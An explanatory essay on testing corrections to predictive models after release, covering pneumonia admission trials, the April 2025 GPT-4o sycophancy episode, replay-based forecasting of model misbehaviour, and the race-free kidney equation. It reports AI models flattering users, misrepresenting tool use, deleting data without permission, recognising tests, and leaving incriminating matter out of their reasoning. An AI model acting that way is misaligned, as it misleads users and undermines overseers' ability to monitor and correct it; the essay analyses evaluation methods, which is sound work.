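Marrie, Lau and colleagues (2000), in *A controlled trial of a critical pathway for treatment of community-acquired pneumonia*, tested a points score for guiding pneumonia admissions in 19 Canadian hospitals with 1,743 patients. Nine hospitals, chosen at random, used the score, and ten carried on as before. The hospitals using the score admitted 31% of low-risk patients, compared with 49% at the others. The team found no difference in deaths, complications or quality of life.

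This trial is much better evidence for using a model in admissions than any score on inpatients, but we can learn little from it about asthma. The nine hospitals also adopted a particular antibiotic and new treatment guidelines, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the points. The other hospitals used no model, so the trial did not compare a version that treats asthma as protective with one that doesn't.

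I know of no medical trial that does compare an original model with a corrected one in this way.

The trial would need far fewer patients if it randomised only those for whom the two versions give different advice. Suppose that 10% of patients have asthma, that 5% of them die if admitted and 20% if sent home, and that 11% of other patients die under either version. A trial that randomised all patients between the two versions would need about 6,900 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, because nine patients in ten would get the same advice either way. A trial that randomised only the asthmatics would need about 73 in each group. It would also expose far fewer people to the worse advice, with about 11 extra deaths instead of about 100.

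Detecting a smaller effect requires many more patients. If the death rate at home were 7% instead of 20%, investigators would need about 2,200 asthmatics in each group. Randomising whole hospitals, as the Canadian team did, raises the number further because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, but it stops doctors from applying what they learn from one version to patients in the other group.

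### Who can be randomised

No ethics committee should approve even the smaller trial if doctors are confident that asthmatics need intensive care. Investigators can justify assigning treatment at random only when experts are unsure which option is better. Corrections with stronger outside evidence are therefore harder to test this way.

Trials are still possible among patients at lower risk. The Pittsburgh team wrote in 1997 that randomly assigning pneumonia patients to home or hospital would be unethical. *Outpatient care compared with hospitalization for community-acquired pneumonia* (Carratalà, Fernández-Sabé and colleagues, 2005) reported a trial that did so with 224 patients whom the points system placed at fairly low risk. Treatment succeeded for 83.6% of the outpatients and 80.7% of the inpatients. The trial excluded people with low blood oxygen, so the result does not apply to someone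 having a serious asthma attack. A similar trial might be acceptable for people with mild pneumonia and stable asthma, the asthmatics for whom the right correction is least clear.

Companies can randomise much more freely, because a bad video does little harm. Kuaishou now permanently inserts random videos into its feeds and trains on users' reactions to them. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender with one part trained on ordinary data and another on the random videos. The second part makes the final predictions, but training moves them closer to the first part's wherever those are more accurate, since too much correction could reduce engagement and revenue. In A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users, the system increased long-term engagement and the range of users' interests.

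Those tests show that the new system changed what people did, which no score on stored data can show. They don't show whether people were better off, because the company chose engagement as an outcome, and people may keep returning to an app for reasons they would not endorse. Randomising removes the bias in who gets which version, but if the outcome is a poor proxy for benefit, the trial accurately measures only the effect on that proxy. The A/B test that OpenAI ran before releasing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o had this weakness. In a trial of an admissions model, investigators who counted only hospital days saved would favour a version that sends asthmatics home, so they would also need to follow the patients and count deaths and later emergency admissions.

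## Outcomes after release

A test set records what happened before anyone acted on the model being tested. Once a hospital uses an admissions model, doctors may follow its advice, ignore it, or use the model on patients its developers never considered. People who first used a chatbot for help with code may later ask it about their marriages. Developers can learn only from actual use how people respond to a model and how they fare as a result.

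Comparing outcomes before and after a correction can mislead. Suppose a hospital switches to a corrected admissions model in March, and the death rate among its pneumonia patients falls from 11% in winter to 9% in spring. The correction may have caused the drop, but so may the end of flu season. Developers also tend to correct a model after a run of bad results, and if those were partly bad luck, the next results will probably be better even without a correction.

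A comparison group removes much of this problem. If a similar hospital kept the old model and its death rate fell from 11% to 9.5% over the same months, the season probably explains about 1.5 points of the first hospital's 2-point drop, which leaves half a point for the correction. This calculation assumes that both death rates would have changed by the same amount without the correction, so it fails if the first hospital also hired more nurses in March.

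In a staged release, 20 hospitals might switch to the new model four at a time, in random order. Each month, analysts compare the hospitals that have switched with those that haven't. A harmful mistake would reach only four hospitals at first. The comparison ends when the last hospitals switch, so developers who worry about slow effects, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, need to keep a randomly chosen group on the old model for longer.

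The size of that group is a compromise. Suppose 100,000 people use a product, about 2% of them come to some recorded harm each year, and the company keeps 5% of them on the old model. The measured difference in harm between the versions is uncertain by about 0.4 percentage points either way. The company could detect a change from 2% to 3%, but not one from 2% to 2.2%. An even split would reduce the uncertainty to less than 0.2 points, but would leave 50,000 people on the old model, which the developers believe is worse.

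### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a GPT-4o update that went wrong. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models using several reward signals, which score the models' answers. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

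Most of OpenAI's checks on this update favoured the more sycophantic model. The update wasn't an attempt to correct sycophancy, but a correction would face the same checks. Scores on fixed test sets generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the quantitative results, and it released the update.

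The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded on Sunday night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

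Users approve of sycophantic answers that harm them, so an A/B test that measures only approval cannot reveal the harm. Suppose a flattering model raises the share of thumbs-up ratings from 80% to 83% and the share of users who make a rash decision from 1% to 1.5%. A larger test would measure the first change more precisely but still miss the second. If a correction reversed both changes, the test would show only the drop in approval, and the correction would look like a failure.

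In that first statement, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help when people come to regret the advice they got. But someone who ended a friendship because a chatbot took their side may still be satisfied a year later. Developers therefore also need to measure outcomes that don't depend on users' approval, such as whether the model corrects users who have their facts wrong.

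OpenAI also committed to blocking releases based on testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. The testers were right this time, but one case is weak evidence of how reliable their doubts are. To judge that, we would need to know how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine.

### Measuring the repair

OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic by grading its replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the grade as a reward (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a fixed set of messages that could draw out a bad reply, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a drop of 64%. The version that reasons before it answers scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI graded a random sample of real replies and found sycophancy 69% less common for free users and 75% less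 common for paying users.

This time the randomised test measured the fault itself, and its result roughly agrees with the offline one. But these figures are relative, and the system card doesn't give the share of real replies that were still sycophantic. A bigger concern is that if the grader behind these results resembled the one that supplied the reward, the model may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that graders recognise. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that training against a particular fault can produce a version of it that people don't notice, which is more dangerous. Mowshowitz still considered subtler flattery a large improvement on the blatant kind in the short term.

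Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives more detailed figures, based on about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answers and 9% when they did not.

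Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations that imitated this pushback and used them to train two new models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It tested them by having them continue real conversations, submitted by users as feedback, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. This test is deliberately hard because a model tends to stay consistent with earlier replies that appear to be its own. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6, and both new models also improved on other topics.

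Testing on conversations where the old model failed can make any successor look better, because those failures were partly chance. Suppose a model gives a sycophantic reply 30% of the time in each of 1,000 similar conversations. It will fail in about 300 of them, but if developers rerun it on those 300, it will fail in only about 90. Developers therefore need to compare the new model's score with a fresh run of the old model on the same conversations.

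Even a fair comparison of two model generations doesn't isolate the effect of the correction, because much else changes between them. For this reason, Anthropic makes no causal claim about its new training data. A second copy of Opus 4.7, trained without the artificial conversations, would have provided a comparison group.

Evidence from outside the companies is less encouraging. In the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, Vladimir Gubailovsky describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that grew worse. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's and Anthropic's results, because each company compared only its own models, using its own grader.

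### Replaying real conversations

Developers can't observe how people will use a model before its release, but they can test it on how people used the last one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe how OpenAI does this:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
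2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and automatic graders count the known kinds.
4. The resulting rates serve as a forecast. After release, the team applies the same graders to real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tools, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. However, the team made these forecasts with a version of the method that it had updated after the release.

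OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 across all the releases, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies would typically mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2.

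Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. The first, available for only nine categories, used OpenAI's standard tests, which consist of difficult conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The second assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

| Simpler forecast | Categories where replay was closer | Categories where replay was closer, if the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold |
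|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 |
| No change from the previous model | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 |

The last column needs careful reading because nobody knows before release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on those that do. Over all 20 categories, replay was not better on average than assuming no change. But where a rate changed at least 1.5-fold, replay correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult conversations. Conversations chosen for past failures are useful for finding weak points, but they are poor predictors of how common a fault will be.

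To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The users' messages were then exactly right, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation, such as tools that behaved differently. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. Without its effect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Replay also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. Models can often distinguish artificial tests from real use, and if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a correction may appear to work and then fail after release. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reports in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 showed in 14% of samples that it recognised an alignment test, and could not rule out that the model behaves better in such tests than elsewhere. Williams and colleagues asked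 GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and about 99% or more of the examples from traditional tests.

Replay would have suited the GPT-4o update. If someone had thought to check for sycophancy, OpenAI could have had both versions answer the same ordinary messages and graded the answers for it. The accuracy figures above don't show how well this would have worked, because sycophancy is not among the 19 categories that *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists for the same method. The closest category is emotional reliance. Replay replaces only a single reply, so it can't show how a user would react to a less agreeable model over weeks. It also misses faults that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI.

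Outside researchers don't have the companies' private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried replay with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues report that estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. WildChat worked much worse for faults that mostly arise when a model does long tasks with tools, which are rare in such old conversations.

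OpenAI now publishes these forecasts for new models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecasts that, compared with GPT-5.5, unacceptable replies on mental health will fall by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies, and sexual content that breaks OpenAI's rules will rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%. But OpenAI had changed its method so much since the previous system card that it could not fairly check the forecasts it had made for GPT-5.5.

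OpenAI's internal use of the method provides some confirmation. Replayed coding tasks suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, would more often take actions that were seriously unwanted, such as deleting data without permission. Monitoring then showed increases of similar size when OpenAI's staff used the model. This was only partly a forecast, because some of the replayed tasks came from staff already using a nearly finished version.

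OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the same kind of replay for the next model, Astra, which received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol on matched tasks. However, the graders looked for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning, and the card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the fall could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the graders missed. Other tests in the card also found large improvements, so missed misbehaviour is unlikely to explain the whole fall, but the true reduction may be smaller than 53%.

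### Race in the kidney equation

Laboratories across the United States adopted a correction to how they estimate kidney function, and it has been in use long enough to affect patients. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), roughly how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The standard equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, higher creatinine at the same measured GFR.

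Critics objected that race is a social category and a crude stand-in for biology, and that the multiplier could delay care by making Black patients' kidneys look healthier. In July 2020, two American kidney organisations formed a task force to reassess the multiplier. The task force recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt a new equation, refitted without race, as *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* describes.

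Researchers could test this correction against a better label, because some patients have had their GFR measured directly. Lesley Inker and colleagues did so in 2021 with 4,050 people who were not in the data used to fit the new equation. These are the median errors, in the usual units (millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size):

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
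| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The new equation's error for Black patients is about as large as the old one's, but in the opposite direction. The error grew for everyone else, and the gap between the groups widened from 3.2 units to 7.5. At least 85% of estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value with every equation. The correction is hard to justify by accuracy alone. *CYSTATIN C*, a review on kidney disease in diabetes, notes that European laboratory chemists still support the 2009 equation, but without its separate values for Black patients.

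The case for the new equation depends on how its errors affect patients. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that people in the United States can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when their GFR falls below 20. With the old multiplier, a Black patient reached 20 only when the result before multiplication had fallen to about 17.3, a delay of about 16 months for someone losing two units a year. An estimate that is too low for Black patients instead lets them start building up waiting time early, which harms them less than starting late.

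In June 2022, the national transplant network adopted a rule requiring hospitals to use race-free estimates for new registrations, which took effect in late July. The rule did not help Black patients already on the list, so a second rule, in effect from January 2023, required hospitals to recalculate their waiting times. The Associated Press reported that by March 2024, about 14,000 people had gained an average of two years of waiting-time credit.

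*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one hospital gained waiting time, with an average of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. Another 104 gained nothing because the hospital lacked the old laboratory results needed to recalculate their dates. The rest had already received a transplant, left the list or died. Comparing equations on stored data would not have revealed that missing laboratory results would exclude almost as many patients as the policy helped.

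The new rule almost automatically gives patients more waiting time, so these figures show that the hospital applied it but don't show whether patients lived longer. Finding that out would require counting transplants and deaths, including those of other patients, because kidneys are scarce and moving one person up the list moves others down. A before-and-after comparison would be particularly unreliable because the rules for sharing kidneys between regions changed in 2021 and the pandemic had disrupted transplants. A better study might compare hospitals that recalculated waiting times early with those that did so late.

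Doctors also use the same estimate to set the doses of drugs that the kidneys remove, and an estimate that is too low can lead them to give too small a dose or withhold a drug. An underestimate that helps a Black patient join the transplant list could therefore harm the same patient in cancer treatment.

In 2024, Anna Zink, Ziad Obermeyer and Emma Pierson raised a more general objection to removing race, in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*. They studied bowel cancer prediction in 77,836 adults. Family history of cancer predicted the disease less well for Black participants, perhaps because medical records and relatives' diagnoses are less complete. A model without race gave "no family history" the same weight for everyone, and it underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and placed more Black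 participants in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

Removing race could improve Black patients' access to transplants but worsen their access to cancer screening. Developers need to know what race stands for in their model and how people will use its output. Measuring the missing quantity directly is better where possible. For kidneys, laboratories can add cystatin C, a blood protein whose level does not depend on race. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* pooled studies of equations that use both creatinine and cystatin C and found an average error of 1.8 units in Black and other participants alike, though the interval for Black participants included errors in either direction.

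### Accurate predictions that do harm

Hospitals that monitor a model after release usually check whether its predictions are still accurate. In the 2025 journal version of their paper on self-fulfilling prophecies, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model can pass this check while harming patients. In a version of their radiotherapy example with invented numbers, a centre at first gives radiotherapy to all its patients, 100 with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. An accurate model learns the one-year survival rate of each group. The centre then reserves radiotherapy for patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

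| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival | 70% | 40% | – |
| Survival before the policy | 70% | 40% | 0.65 |
| Survival after the policy | 70% | 15% | 0.78 |

The policy caused 25 more deaths, and the AUC went up. The model ranked patients with fast-growing tumours lower, and without treatment more of them died, which made the ranking more accurate.

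A calibration check, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, would flag a problem here, because the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 15% survived. But a model can also fail this check because it helped patients. Suppose a corrected admissions model predicts that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die at home, so doctors send them all to intensive care, and 5% die. The prediction is four times the actual death rate because the doctors acted on it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, in their simplified setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after release is useless for treatment decisions, because using it did not change anyone's outcome. Hospitals therefore need a comparison group to find out whether patients do better with the model than without it.

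### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

If the hospital's developers treat that 20% as an error and retrain the admissions model on the new records, they will bring back the asthma rule. Those records show that 5% of asthmatics die, so the retrained model will class them as low risk. If doctors follow it and send asthmatics home, 20% will die, and the next retrained model will class them as high risk again. As long as doctors always follow the model and developers train only on the latest records, the model will alternate between classing asthmatics as high risk and dangerously classing them as low risk.

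In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2021), James Liley and colleagues showed that repeated retraining can lead to such an alternation or settle on a prediction that includes the model's own effect. Predictions can settle when doctors adjust extra care to the predicted risk. Suppose a group's death rate is 20% without extra care, and extra care lowers it by half the predicted risk. A prediction of 20% brings deaths down to 10%, so the retrained model predicts 10%. Doctors then give less extra care and deaths rise to 15%. The next two rounds of retraining lead to death rates of 12.5% and 13.75%. The predictions approach 13.3%, which is accurate for patients whose doctors use that prediction. Without extra care, the patients' risk would still be 20%. Better methods of fitting the model don't solve this, and Liley and colleagues show that they can even make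 its actual performance worse.

One remedy they discuss is to leave one group of people unscored and retrain only on that group. The group's outcomes show what happens under ordinary care, without the model's influence. The group must be large enough to train a good model, but everyone in it goes without whatever benefit the score provides.

Even a group treated without scores would not be enough to validate the asthma correction. Asthmatics with pneumonia ordinarily received intensive care, so the group's records would show the same pattern from which the model learned the asthma rule. Developers would also have to record which treatment each patient received and why, and keep the correction through every retraining until they had outcomes from comparable asthmatics treated at home.
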